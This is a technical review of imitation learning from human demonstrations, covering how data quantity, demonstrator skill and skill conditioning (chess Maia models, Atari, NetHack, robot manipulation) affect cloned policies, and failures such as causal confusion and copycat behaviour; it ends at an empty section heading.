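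A newer method might solve the problem that made the early NetHack attempt fail. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts with a video model, trained on recordings of people playing, that generates a picture of what should happen next. The agent guesses which keys would produce that picture, presses them, and records what happens. Even a wrong guess yields a correct training example, because the recording shows what those keys actually did. Training on these examples gradually improves the guesses, so the agent gets further into the game and collects examples that random play would never reach.

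In *Minecraft*, after about 140 hours of game time, the agent crafted an iron pickaxe in 15.6% of episodes. It used no rewards or recorded human actions, but a hand-written program picked its next subgoal. On 24 standard control tasks and games, the method did much better than a version of behavioural cloning from observations that kept retraining its inverse dynamics model on the agent's own play.

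Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that some actions leave no visible trace, but they expect a small amount of labelled data to deal with this limitation. NetHack has several such actions. For example, searching a wall and finding nothing looks the same as resting for a turn.

### Play against the amount of data

The 2022 *Minecraft* work included an early experiment on how play depends on the amount of data. OpenAI trained agents on anything from one hour of data to the full 70,000 hours. Agents trained on more data gathered more wood and crafted more items. Without further training, agents made crafting tables, an early step in the game, only if they had learned from more than 5,000 hours. After further training on contractors' play, only the agent trained on the most data made stone tools.

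This is the closest thing to a curve of playing performance against the amount of human data, but several things change at once. The datasets of up to 1,000 hours came from the contractors and had true labels, while the larger ones came from online video and were labeled by the inverse dynamics model. Most of the policies had 71 million parameters, but the one trained on the full dataset had half a billion, so the improvement at the largest size combines the effects of more data and a larger network. The experiment is therefore best read as a demonstration that the method works. The agents' later success at finding diamonds depended on an additional stage of reinforcement learning.

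In a more recent side experiment, Yue and colleagues trained an inverse dynamics model on all their labelled recordings and used it to label about ten times as much online video. They then trained a 600-million-parameter policy on that video, followed by the original recordings. This policy reached a substantially lower test loss than one of the same size trained only on the original recordings, but it played no better. It completed a *Hovercraft* lap in 38 seconds, against 38.1 for the other policy, and scored 24 on *Simple-FPS*, against 26.5. Viewers showed no significant preference for it in real games.

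Yue and colleagues suspect that the online videos taught the policy to move in ways that belong to other games and look odd in the ones they tested. The labels may also have been poor in unfamiliar games, where nobody could check them against the keys the players actually pressed. Training on a much larger and more varied collection of human play lowered the loss but did not help the agent play better, a result that would not be expected from the correlation found with a single expert. This was only one comparison at one network size, so it is not conclusive.

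*Lumine* (2025), a report from ByteDance's Seed research group, describes an agent that learned to play *Genshin Impact*, a large open-world game, from 1,731 hours of recorded human play, then from 200 hours of play paired with instructions and 15 hours paired with written reasoning. The agent completed a main storyline that takes people about five hours, and the report describes its efficiency as comparable to that of human players. It also finished long missions in two other games without further training. The agent started from a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, and what that model had already learned from text and images may explain why the agent needed only a quarter as much play as Yue and colleagues used.

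During the first stage of training, the agent learned to interact with objects, then to fight and use menus, and then to navigate and use the game's special mechanics. This order describes progress during training, so it does not show how the same network would perform with half or twice the recordings. The collection contains 1,731 hours, which is too few to show whether success levels off after several thousand hours.

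Video training now uses far more data than this. Ryu and colleagues report that Pantograph trained its agent Pan-4B on 500,000 hours of internet video and still needed about 2,000 hours of labelled expert play.

### The missing experiment

On human recordings, loss falls smoothly with more data, and larger networks gain more when data are plentiful. No study has measured how return changes with the amount of unique human play while deliberately varying the mix of players. Pearce and colleagues used data from everyone who played *Bleeding Edge*, Yue and colleagues used people they considered experts, and the online videos came from whoever chose to post them. These studies also differ in game, network design and labels, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of the players.

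NetHack would suit the experiment well. Hambro and colleagues' collection lists the player's pseudonym, character and final score for every human game, and its software can select games by any of these. Researchers could build several datasets with the same number of steps: one from a few strong players, one from hundreds of players with similar scores, and one from all players. They could repeat this at 10 and 100 times the size, train small and large networks on each dataset, and have every network play 1,000 games.

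If the mixture of styles only makes actions less predictable, the loss curves should have the same slope but level off at different values. If large networks benefit from learning to recognise many kinds of player, the gap between small and large networks should be wider on the mixed data than on the uniform data. Scores could follow the loss, as they did with AutoAscend, or they could stop rising while the loss continues to fall, because the network is learning to predict weak players more accurately.

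A baseline from one player's games would be hard to build, because the average player in the collection has only about 31 games and 200,000 steps, compared with billions of samples from AutoAscend. Groups of similar players are a more realistic comparison.

The experiment would also need better labels than random play can give. AutoAscend's recordings are an obvious source because they include the true keys, contain every available action, and cover the early and middle parts of the game. An inverse dynamics model trained on them should label most human games much more accurately. Its labels would still be unreliable in the late game, which AutoAscend does not reach and which only the strongest players' recordings contain.

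## Players of unequal skill

If recordings from many players go into one dataset, the network with the lowest loss reproduces the proportions in which the whole group chose each action. The group changes from one position to the next, however, because good and bad players reach different positions. For a situation $h$, a perfect clone's policy is

$$\pi(a \mid h) = \sum_i w_i(h)\, \pi_i(a \mid h)$$

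Here $\pi_i$ is player $i$'s own policy, and $w_i(h)$ is the share of the recorded visits to $h$ that player $i$ made.

Suppose beginners made 90% of the visits to NetHack's first dungeon level, and strong players made 99% of the visits to the thirtieth. The clone plays mostly like a beginner on the first level and, if it reaches the thirtieth, almost exactly like a strong player there. A clone that sees a long history of the game can estimate the mix of players more accurately, because earlier moves help to show how good the player is.

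### When the average beats the best player

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proved in *Transcendence* (2024) that a clone that samples from these probabilities cannot beat the best player if all the players meet the same situations and contribute equally. Each action in effect comes from a player drawn at random, so the clone's expected reward is the average of the players' rewards, which cannot exceed the best player's.

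The limit no longer applies if the weights vary between kinds of position. Two chess players might each find a good move 60% of the time, with player A finding one in 90% of opening positions and 30% of endgame positions, and player B the reverse. If each supplies half the recordings of both phases, the clone also finds 60%. If A supplies 80% of the openings and B 80% of the endgames, the clone finds 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% in both phases, better than either player. If each instead supplies 80% of the recordings in their weaker phase, the clone finds only 42%.

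Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, express this as a condition. A sampling clone of two players can beat both of them only if

$$\mathbb{E}_h\big[(r_A(h) - r_B(h))\,(w_A(h) - w_B(h))\big] > 0$$

where $r_A(h)$ is the reward A can expect in situation $h$, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over the situations in the test. Each player must tend to appear more often in the situations that they handle better. The condition is necessary but not sufficient.

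NetHack partly satisfies this condition, because weak players rarely reach the deep levels. But every game starts on the first level, where beginners have the most weight in the data, and a clone that dies there can't use what it learned about deeper levels.

### Sampling or taking the likeliest move

A clone can also always choose its most probable action instead of sampling from its predicted probabilities. Suppose every player finds the best move in a position half the time and otherwise picks evenly among ten worse moves. A clone that learns these frequencies gives the best move a probability of 50% and each of the others 5%. It plays the best move half the time if it samples, as the players did, but every time if it chooses the most probable move.

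A setting called temperature covers the range in between. Sampling at temperature $\tau$ means raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. At $\tau = 1$ nothing changes. At $\tau = 0.5$ the probability of the best move in this example rises to 91%, and it approaches 100% as $\tau$ approaches zero. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues show that sampling at a low temperature amounts to a majority vote among the players.

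Taking an imitation model's most likely move works like a vote among the players it learned from, and the vote helps only if their mistakes differ. If 60% of the players fall for the same tempting capture and 40% find the best move, sampling from the model produces the best move 40% of the time, while taking the most likely move never produces it. A trap that fools one beginner usually fools many others, so beginners may outvote the good players in the positions where skill matters most.

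The same reasoning applies to a single demonstrator. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that a low-temperature clone can beat one expert whose mistakes are random. Lowering the temperature can therefore get a clone past the limit that Tuyls and colleagues describe for clones of a single expert, but it probably helps little with AutoAscend, whose mistakes come from fixed rules and recur in every game.

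In fast games, a majority vote can also go wrong when everyone plays well. In their Atari and *Doom* experiments, Kanervisto and colleagues found that sampling worked better than always taking the most likely action. They do not explain why, but timing is a likely reason. Suppose every player jumps over a gap once during a 20-frame window, and about 5% of them jump in each frame. The most likely action in every frame is to keep running, so an agent that always takes it runs into the gap. An agent that samples its actions has a $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%, chance of jumping in that window.

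### Chess clones that outplay their sources

Chess suits this question because millions of people play online, and each has a rating that rises when they win and falls when they lose. By the usual formula, a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 75%, counting a draw as half a win.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on games from the chess site Lichess. One was trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The transformers learned to predict the written record of a game one character at a time, without being given the board or the rules. Each then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

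At a temperature close to zero, the first two networks reached a rating of about 1500. A player at that level would take more than 90% of the points against the best players in the first network's training data. At a temperature of 1, neither network outperformed the players it was trained on. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not do so at any temperature.

The improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the first network's temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Its average chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points per position, but by more than five in some positions. This is consistent with weak players mostly playing reasonable moves and losing through occasional blunders that differ from player to player.

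Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the third network's failure to a lack of diversity. In common positions, players in the 1000 group spread their choices over the most moves, followed by the 1300 group and then the 1500 group. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. The evidence comes from three networks and a measure that covers mainly openings and endgames, because most middle-game positions occur only once. The pattern could also reflect a limit on how well a network of this size can play without seeing the board, since all the successful clones stopped near 1500.

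Abreu and colleagues later tested the conditions more precisely, using invented facts instead of moves. They created artificial writers who each got part of a large set of facts right and the rest wrong, then trained a small language model on their writing. With 100 writers who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer. The correct answer only had to be more common than any single wrong one. When the model sampled its answers instead, it was about as accurate as one writer.

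In a second experiment, each writer knew 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in particular subjects. The model became almost perfectly accurate when there were enough writers and they wrote mostly about subjects they knew, but its accuracy fell as they wrote more about other subjects. It was much harder for the model to combine knowledge from several writers to answer questions that none of them could answer. It got 34% of these right, compared with 20% for simple guessing rules.

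### Filtering by score: the Atari Grand Challenge

The obvious remedy for bad demonstrations is to discard them. Kurin, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) tried this in *The Atari Grand Challenge Dataset*, using about 45 hours of play in five Atari games. Visitors to a website played the games in their browsers, and their skill varied enormously, with scores in *Q\*bert* ranging from 25 to 41,425.

For each game, the researchers trained one agent on all the episodes and others on the top 50%, 25% and 5% by final score. Every agent then played 100 games. The table gives the average scores.

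| Game | All episodes | Top 50% | Top 25% | Top 5% | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Space Invaders* | 125 | 90 | 127 | 144 | 156 |
| *Q\*bert* | 146 | 127 | 179 | 545 | 162 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 250 | 308 | 271 | 418 | 211 |
| *Video Pinball* | 8,823 | 11,216 | 24,351 | 17,775 | 30,368 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 7 | 4 | 22 | 36 | 0 |

Kurin and colleagues conclude that stricter filtering gives better performance. Training on the top 5% of the data produced the best agent in four of the five games, but the score did not rise with every step of filtering in any game. In three games, the agent trained on the better half of the data scored lower than the one trained on all of it, though the difference was clearly larger than the noise only in *Space Invaders*. The agents trained on the top 5% beat random play in only three games. One of these was *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent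 scored 36 points and the best human in the dataset scored 27,900.

The experiment also cannot show that expertise matters more than quantity, because filtering changes both. In the later, larger version of the collection that Kanervisto and colleagues used, the top 5% of episodes contain between 10% and 18% of the frames, depending on the game. All of Kurin and colleagues' agents trained for the same million updates, so those trained on the most strictly filtered data saw each frame roughly five to ten times as often as those trained on all the data, and learned from fewer players.

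Training on less data should have made the filtered agents worse, so their large gain in *Q\*bert* is fairly good evidence that skilled demonstrations help. Comparing the effects of skill and quantity would also require agents trained on a random 5% of the episodes, and agents trained on increasing amounts of play at a fixed skill level.

The learning method may have been a bigger problem than the data. Instead of using behaviour cloning, Kurin and colleagues trained their agents to estimate the value of each action from the recorded rewards, with a penalty that kept the estimate for the human's action above the others. Kanervisto and colleagues later used plain cloning on the same collection and scored 9,692 points in *Q\*bert* from the top 5% of episodes, almost 18 times as many as Kurin's agents. They also matched each action with the image from five frames earlier, to allow for human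 reaction time.

### Small good datasets and large mixed ones

With plain cloning, the benefit of filtering varied by game. In *Q\*bert*, Kanervisto and colleagues' agents scored barely better than random play when trained on all the data, but reached more than 20% of the human score when trained on the top 5%. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the amount of filtering made no clear difference.

They then reduced the data much further:

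| Game | Training data | Frames | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | Best two episodes | 28,330 | 515 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | All episodes | 2,829,068 | 774 |
| *Space Invaders* | Best two episodes | 20,112 | 193 |
| *Space Invaders* | All episodes | 4,005,345 | 190 |

In *Space Invaders*, an agent trained on two good games did as well as one trained on 905 games by players of all skill levels, though both were only slightly better than random play, which scores about 159. In *Q\*bert*, performance fell sharply when the agent was trained on fewer episodes than the top 5%, so the number of good games still mattered.

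Kanervisto and colleagues recommend data quality over quantity. The advice fits their experiments, which used at most about 21 hours of play per game and a small network of a few layers with no memory. Such a network could hardly learn to recognise who was playing. The result gives little evidence about networks a thousand times larger, which can use the extra variety.

Kanervisto and colleagues also used *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019), a collection of 117 hours of play in 20 games by only four amateurs. The game waited at every frame until the player pressed a key, though holding a key down made it run at 20 frames a second. The players' average score in 15 minutes of *Space Invaders*, 3,527, was higher than the best score in the Grand Challenge collection. Kanervisto and colleagues trained their best *Space Invaders* agent, which scored 565 points, on about 332,000 frames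 of this slower play. Good demonstrations can therefore come from better recording conditions as well as better players.

Demonstrations from equally skilled players can differ in how well they train a network. Kanervisto and colleagues recorded three people in a *Doom* level where the player collects medical kits to stay alive. All three got the highest possible score in every recorded game, but agents cloned from a single player's games averaged between 4 and 11 points, depending on the player. The best of these agents did slightly better than one trained on all three players' games. In a more complicated level with many enemies and weapons, the combined data produced the best agent. Some playing styles appear to be easier to copy than others, and varied data may help more in complex games.

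The clearest comparison of one person with several comes from *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021). For each task, one proficient operator recorded 200 demonstrations, and six operators (two good, two adequate and two inexperienced) recorded 50 each. The next table gives success rates in a simulated task where a robot arm must pick up a square nut and place it on a rod. It compares a network that saw only the current moment with one that had a memory of recent steps.

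| Demonstrators | Demonstrations | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One proficient operator | 200 | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| All six operators | 300 | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| Two good operators | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Two good and two inexperienced | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| Two inexperienced operators | 100 | 22.0% | 39.3% |

Mandlekar and colleagues found that 200 demonstrations from one proficient person were more useful than 300 from six people of mixed skill. Adding the demonstrations from inexperienced operators lowered the success rate of the network without memory from 58.7% to 46.7%, but raised that of the network with memory from 66.0% to 73.3%. Memory might let a network work out from the last few movements which kind of operator it is copying, but they did not test this, and memory also helps a network keep track of the task.

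For the network with memory, adding 100 demonstrations from inexperienced operators gained 7 points, while using 200 from the proficient operator instead of 100 from the good pair gained 18. This suggests that poor demonstrations were worth a little under half as much as good ones, though the comparison is loose because the operators were different people. Whether poor demonstrations helped at all depended on the network.

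### Telling the network how good the player was

Researchers can label every recording with the player's skill and give the network that label as an input, instead of discarding the weak players' recordings. The clone then learns an average over players of about the same strength.

Work on chess began with a separate network for each skill level. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) introduced Maia, nine networks trained to predict the moves people make, including bad ones. The training data for each network was 12 million Lichess games between players in one 100-point rating band, from 1100 to 1900. Each network was most accurate for players at or slightly above the level it had trained on. The 1100 network peaked at 50.8%, for players rated 1200, and the 1900 network peaked at 52.9%, for players rated 1900. The 1900 network predicted only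 46% of the moves of 1100-rated players.

Skill therefore changes the moves enough to matter, but the networks for ratings 1100 and 1900 still predicted the same move in 65% of positions. Each of the nine separate networks has to learn this shared behavior from its own data.

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the separate Maia networks with one network that receives the position and the rating categories of both players. Its accuracy, averaged over three groups of players, was 53.3%, compared with 51.4% for the best single Maia network. A version trained on a subset of the data still reached 52.7%, so most of the gain came from the design. The predictions were also more consistent, with the probability of the correct move rising steadily with the rating in 27% of sampled positions, compared with 1% for the separate networks. *Playing Dumb* (2026) isolates the effect of the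 rating on Maia-2's predictions by changing the rating while keeping the position and the network's weights fixed.

Rating categories can separate players of nearly equal skill, such as those rated 1099 and 1101. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, avoided this in their model, Allie, which learns one list of numbers for a very weak player, rated 500, and another for a very strong one, rated 3000. It represents players in between as a blend of the two, so a player rated 1500 is 60% the weak list and 40% the strong one. Ratings with few games then benefit from games at lower and higher ratings. Most Lichess games involve average players, so the researchers also discarded games until each band of 100 points had about the same number, which left 91 million for training.

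Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, compared these models with their own, Maia-3, on 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games.

| Model | Parameters | How it receives the rating | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest band | 92 million in total | A separate network per band | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | Category | 52.0% |
| Allie | 355 million | Blend | 55.7% |
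| Maia-3, small | 5 million | Blend | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, medium | 23 million | Blend | 56.6% |
| Maia-3, large | 79 million | Blend | 57.1% |

Maia-2 is at a disadvantage here because it trained on slower games and receives only the current position as input, while Allie and Maia-3 also receive earlier moves. Within the Maia-3 family, larger networks better predicted the moves of players of mixed skill, but each increase in size helped less than the last. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues similarly found that doubling Allie's size had only a small effect, and they concluded that the number of human games available was the main limit. Yet Maia-3 did better with less than a quarter of Allie's parameters, so the design of the network mattered too. Maia-3 also used two and a half years of games, compared with one year for Allie.

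Some apparent differences in skill come from information the network lacks. For example, a strong player may blunder because only five seconds remain. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) adds the players' clocks to a model with 79 million parameters. The model beat Maia-3 by 1.34 percentage points overall and by 4.92 points when players were almost out of time. Shuffling the clock readings removed 4.3 of those 4.9 points, which is good evidence that the gain came from the clock rather than the different training data.

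The label can also be the player's identity, if there is enough data. According to *Matilda* (2026), fine-tuning a Maia network on one person's games raised its accuracy by four or five percentage points but took at least 5,000 games, and about 1,000 did not help. A more recent method starts from similar players and needs only about 20 games. Players in the human NetHack collection average 31 games each, which is too few for fine-tuning but perhaps enough for the newer method. *Matilda* also describes a Go network that receives both the player's strength and the era in which they played.

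A model can predict strong players' moves well without playing as well as they do. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues tested several versions of the chess model Allie in 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. The version that looked ahead, searching longer in positions where it predicted a person would think longer, was on average within 49 rating points of its opponents' strength, from 1000 to 2600. The versions without search matched their opponents much less closely, particularly at 2500. A strong player's move often depends on calculation that the game record does not contain, so a clone asked to play like a 2500-rated player imitates that player's habits but does not necessarily do the calculation behind them.

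### Estimating skill from the recordings

Most games and robot tasks have no rating system. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, estimate skill from the demonstrations themselves. Their method, ILEED, needs to know who made each recording but not how good they were. It assumes that demonstrator $i$ follows

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i\, \pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i}{|A|}$$

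where $s$ is the situation, $\pi^*$ is a good policy common to everyone, $|A|$ is the number of possible actions and $\rho_i$ is the demonstrator's expertise, between 0 and 1. With probability $\rho_i$ the demonstrator acts well, and otherwise picks an action at random. Training adjusts $\pi^*$ and all the $\rho_i$ together to make the recordings as probable as possible. If every $\rho_i$ is 1, the method is the same as ordinary behaviour cloning. Expertise can also vary with the situation, for a demonstrator who is good at one part of a task and poor at another.

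The estimates of $\rho$ determine how much weight each player's vote gets. Suppose there are four possible actions, and recordings of other positions give estimates of $\rho = 0.2$ for 60 players and $\rho = 0.9$ for 40. A weak player picks the best action 40% of the time and each other action 20% of the time, so their choice only doubles the odds that the chosen action is the best rather than any given alternative. A strong player picks the best action 92.5% of the time and each other action 2.5% of the time, so their choice multiplies those odds by 37. To combine the votes, we multiply these ratios or add their logarithms, which are 0.69 and 3.61. If all 60 weak players choose one action and all 40 strong players choose another, the totals are 42 and 144, so the strong players' action is judged the best.

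ILEED can therefore avoid a shared mistake that would defeat a simple majority vote, but only if the weak players' choices in other situations show that they are weak. If they outnumber the strong players and make the same mistakes everywhere, the method will treat the mistakes as correct and the strong players as erratic. Beliaev and colleagues acknowledge that using a single number for a player's skill in each situation is a simple model of bad play.

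ILEED's advantage over ordinary behavioral cloning was largest in a small simulated game with moving obstacles, where only one of ten artificial demonstrators was competent and the rest acted almost at random. ILEED earned an average reward of 0.91, and cloning earned 0.18. But cloning earned only 0.63 even when all ten demonstrators were competent, so mixed skill doesn't explain the whole gap.

On Mandlekar and colleagues' human recordings of the nut task, ILEED averaged 66.4% success over seven subsets, compared with 61.6% for cloning with memory. Its advantage was 7 or 8 points with two operators of similar skill and 100 demonstrations, 3 or 4 points with four operators of mixed skill and 200 demonstrations, and zero with all six operators and 300 demonstrations. It is odd that a method that distinguishes good operators from bad ones helped most when the operators were similar. Perhaps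 it mostly helps when data are scarce. Each result averages only three training runs, so the smaller gains may be noise.

Beliaev and colleagues tested the expertise estimates on chess endgames with only kings and pawns. They divided the players into five groups by rating and treated each group as one demonstrator. The estimated expertise rose in the right order, from 0.921 for the lowest group to 0.933 for the highest, although the top two groups were almost equal. ILEED can do worse than the demonstrators when they are all skilled. In a test with three simulated tasks and one specialist in each, it scored 0.70 against 0.44 for the best specialist when the specialists were nearly random outside their own task. When all three were good at every task, ILEED scored 0.89 and they scored 0.94.

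Estimates of expertise should improve with more demonstrators, since there are more people to compare. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) tested a newer method of this kind on a simulated walking robot, with two to eight demonstrators who each supplied 5,000 samples. When all the demonstrators were poor, the errors in the estimates grew as the number of demonstrators fell. The human NetHack collection could supply far more comparisons than any of these tests once its keypresses have reliable labels.

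## What more data corrects and what it does not

A network can also fail even when every demonstrator is good. It may learn to predict the right action from the wrong evidence, and more recordings of the same kind do not always correct this.

### The brake light

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine imagine two identical networks that learn to drive by copying a person. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both predict the driver's actions well. But the first network has learned to brake when the light is on, so on the road it never starts braking, because the light comes on only after it brakes. The second has learned to brake for pedestrians, and drives well. Causal confusion means predicting an action from something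 that accompanies it instead of from what causes it.

Suppose the recording has 20 frames a second and the driver brakes for one second in every ten. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only on the first frame of braking and the first frame after it. That is two frames in every 200, so the rule is 99% accurate. Testing on held-out recordings does not reveal the mistake, because the light and the braking are correlated there too.

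More data helps by supplying more of these decisive frames. A thousand frames include about ten, which is too few to learn what an obstacle looks like, while a million include about 10,000. But the decisive frames remain 1% of the data, and sometimes the real cause is missing from the network's input. If the driver brakes for a pedestrian outside the camera's view, the light provides information that the picture doesn't, so the policy with the lowest possible loss uses the light, even with unlimited data. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes an extreme case in robotics, where part of a policy can reproduce its target exactly by copying one of its inputs, so copying solves the training problem however much data there is.

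De Haan and colleagues measured how the effect depends on dataset size in three Atari games and two control tasks. They trained one network on the ordinary observations and an identical one on those observations plus the expert's previous action, which in Atari appeared as a small number on the screen. As the number of demonstrations increased, the ordinary network approached the expert's reward. The network given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do so or never did. In *Pong* it predicted held-out actions better than the ordinary network but still played worse.

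A little practice in the task corrected the error that remained after the extra demonstrations. The researchers trained a single network to act with any subset of its inputs switched off, then let it try different subsets and kept the inputs that went with high rewards. This method found the right inputs within tens of episodes, both for a car that has to climb a hill and for a one-legged hopping robot. To earn similar rewards, DAgger, which asks the expert about the situations the learner reaches, needed hundreds of expert answers for the car and tens of thousands for the robot.

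### Copying the previous action

Players and drivers mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago, so a network trained to imitate them can predict the next action very well by copying the previous one. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They expect it when the expert's actions change slowly and the network can work out the previous action from its input. Two consecutive images are often enough to reveal that action. A history of images therefore gives the network useful information, such as how fast the car in front is moving, but also makes it possible to copy the previous action.

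The tests used six simulated robots, with policies that saw the last two observations. A separate small network learned to predict each policy's next action from its previous nine. The cloned policies were more predictable than their experts on all six robots. The error in predicting the clone's actions was about 8 times smaller than the error in predicting the expert's for the hopping robot, and almost 40 times smaller for a humanoid. Clones tended to earn less reward the more their predictability exceeded their expert's. Some clones of a running robot never began to move.

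The same pattern appears in a driving experiment that de Haan and colleagues reproduce from other researchers. A network that received the car's recent path had a lower error on held-out recordings than one without it (0.83 against 0.99), but it needed more than twice as many human interventions. Overfitting can't explain this result, since the error on held-out recordings improved.

In driving, copying often takes the form of inertia, where a stopped car stays stopped. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found that the share of episodes that failed because the car stood still rose with the amount of training data. They trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving by a program with full knowledge of a simulated town. The networks received one camera image and the car's own speed. In most conditions the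 networks trained on 10 hours did best, particularly in dense traffic and in an unfamiliar town. Training the network to also predict the car's speed from the image reduced the inertia problem but did not remove it.

Codevilla and colleagues attribute the decline to a lack of variety. All 100 hours came from a single small town, and most driving consists of a few simple behaviours, so extra hours mainly repeated situations already in the data. The result is a little uncertain because success rates varied widely between networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples.

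Researchers also disagree about why imitation learning fails. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* cites one earlier work that attributes failure to the new situations an agent creates by acting, not to causal confusion. The paper also lists robot policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore their instructions. Each of these failures has so far needed its own fix or the general but labor-intensive remedy of querying an expert.

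### Depth, data and the causal rule

Yue and colleagues conclude, more hopefully, that larger networks and larger datasets reduce causal confusion. Their game-playing networks receive the player's true previous keys as input. This makes the agents hold keys for several frames, as people do, but it also makes them prone to copying the previous keys. Copying was pronounced when the networks had little training data and the main network predicted the keys directly. It fell substantially with more data and a small separate network that converts the main network's output into keys.

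They first studied the problem in miniature. The observation contains two yes-or-no features (whether there is an obstacle, and whether the brake light is on from the previous step) and three random numbers. The demonstrator brakes exactly when there is an obstacle, but obstacles last several steps, so the light usually agrees. Their measure of how causal a policy is compares two situations that separate the rules:

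$$c = \log p(\text{brake} \mid \text{obstacle, no light}) - \log p(\text{brake} \mid \text{no obstacle, light})$$

A policy that brakes with 90% probability for an obstacle and 1% for a light alone has $c = 4.5$. A policy that follows the light has a negative $c$. Every network with at least one non-linear layer learned approximately the right rule, and deeper networks learned it faster. A linear network made no progress, even though a linear rule solves the task perfectly.

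The linear result is surprising, because this kind of loss has no bad local minima where a one-layer network can get stuck. The network would probably have found the rule eventually, so the experiment is better evidence about how fast a linear network learns than about what it can learn. The task also favours learning from more data, because the network can see the real cause and the causal rule has a lower loss than the shortcut, so training pushes towards it.

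A commercial game has no such clean test. Yue and colleagues instead measured how much a network's predictions depend on the images:

1. Take 32 recorded sequences of images and keys, and divide each into ten equal chunks.
2. Replace each image, with a probability of 50%, by one from a different scene of the same game. Leave the keys unchanged.
3. At the end of each chunk, compare the network's predictions for the original and the altered sequence.
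4. Add up the differences.

As a formula,

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{32}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \mathrm{KL}(p_{ij} \parallel q_{ij})$$

Here $p_{ij}$ stands for the probabilities the network predicts at the end of chunk $j$ of sequence $i$ when it receives the original images, and $q_{ij}$ for those it predicts when it receives the altered ones. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. A network that only copied the previous keys would score zero.

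The score generally rose with network size and the amount of unique data, except that larger networks did not reliably score higher on the smallest dataset (30 million frames, or roughly 420 hours). The plotted scores lie between about 0.006 and 0.014. For a single key, a divergence of 0.01 is about the difference between a probability of 90% and one of 85%, so even the best networks changed their predictions only slightly when half the images were wrong.

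A network can depend on the images without depending on the right part of them. The brake light in de Haan and colleagues' example is in the image, so a network that brakes in response to it would score well. Confidence may also raise the score, because a nearly certain network's output can change more when the image changes.

The effect of unique data is hard to separate from the effect of longer training. Scores rose throughout training, even after the networks had begun to overfit, and at some stages a 600-million-parameter network trained on 30 million frames outscored one trained on 500 million. Scores increased with dataset size when the researchers compared each network at its lowest test loss. But a network with more unique data can usually train longer before its test loss starts to rise, so part of its higher score may come from the extra training.

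The large networks don't isolate the effect of depth either. The four sizes, from 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters, had 10, 20, 9 and 22 layers. The 600-million-parameter network was the shallowest, and it was twice as wide as the 300-million one. Yue and colleagues also did not test whether a higher score goes with better play among networks of the same size.

Their smallest dataset is four times as long as Codevilla and colleagues' largest and covers more than 40 games instead of one town. More data may therefore worsen copying when it repeats the same scenes and reduce copying when it adds new ones, but nobody has varied repeated and new scenes separately in the same game.

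### When a larger dataset gives a worse policy

If a lack of variety were the whole explanation, a larger dataset should do no harm when both datasets are random samples from the same source. Park and Levine could check this because their robot demonstrations come from a script, which picks random waypoints, joins them with smooth curves, and varies the grasp, speed and strategy. The script occasionally makes a mistake and recovers.

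They trained policies on 10,000 and 50,000 episodes of moving a block, and on 10,000 and 30,000 episodes of a longer task with a block, a drawer, a window and locks. In both tasks, the policies trained on the smaller dataset did slightly better, and the difference was statistically significant across four independently drawn datasets of each size.

Park and Levine consider three explanations. One is that the flow-matching loss they train on measures the wrong thing, so they also measured the squared distance between the policy's motions and the recorded ones. That distance followed performance more closely than the loss did, but it levelled off while performance was still rising, and it did not explain the smaller dataset's advantage.

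Networks four times larger, with 540 million parameters, showed the same reversal. This is some evidence against another explanation, that the original networks were too small to benefit from the extra episodes, but the larger networks had only two training runs per setting.

The remaining idea is that overfitting helps by keeping a policy close to its recorded paths. In two tasks, policies did much worse at their lowest validation loss than at the end of training, when the loss was far higher. That fits the idea, but Park and Levine have not tested it directly.

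### Why unlimited data was not enough

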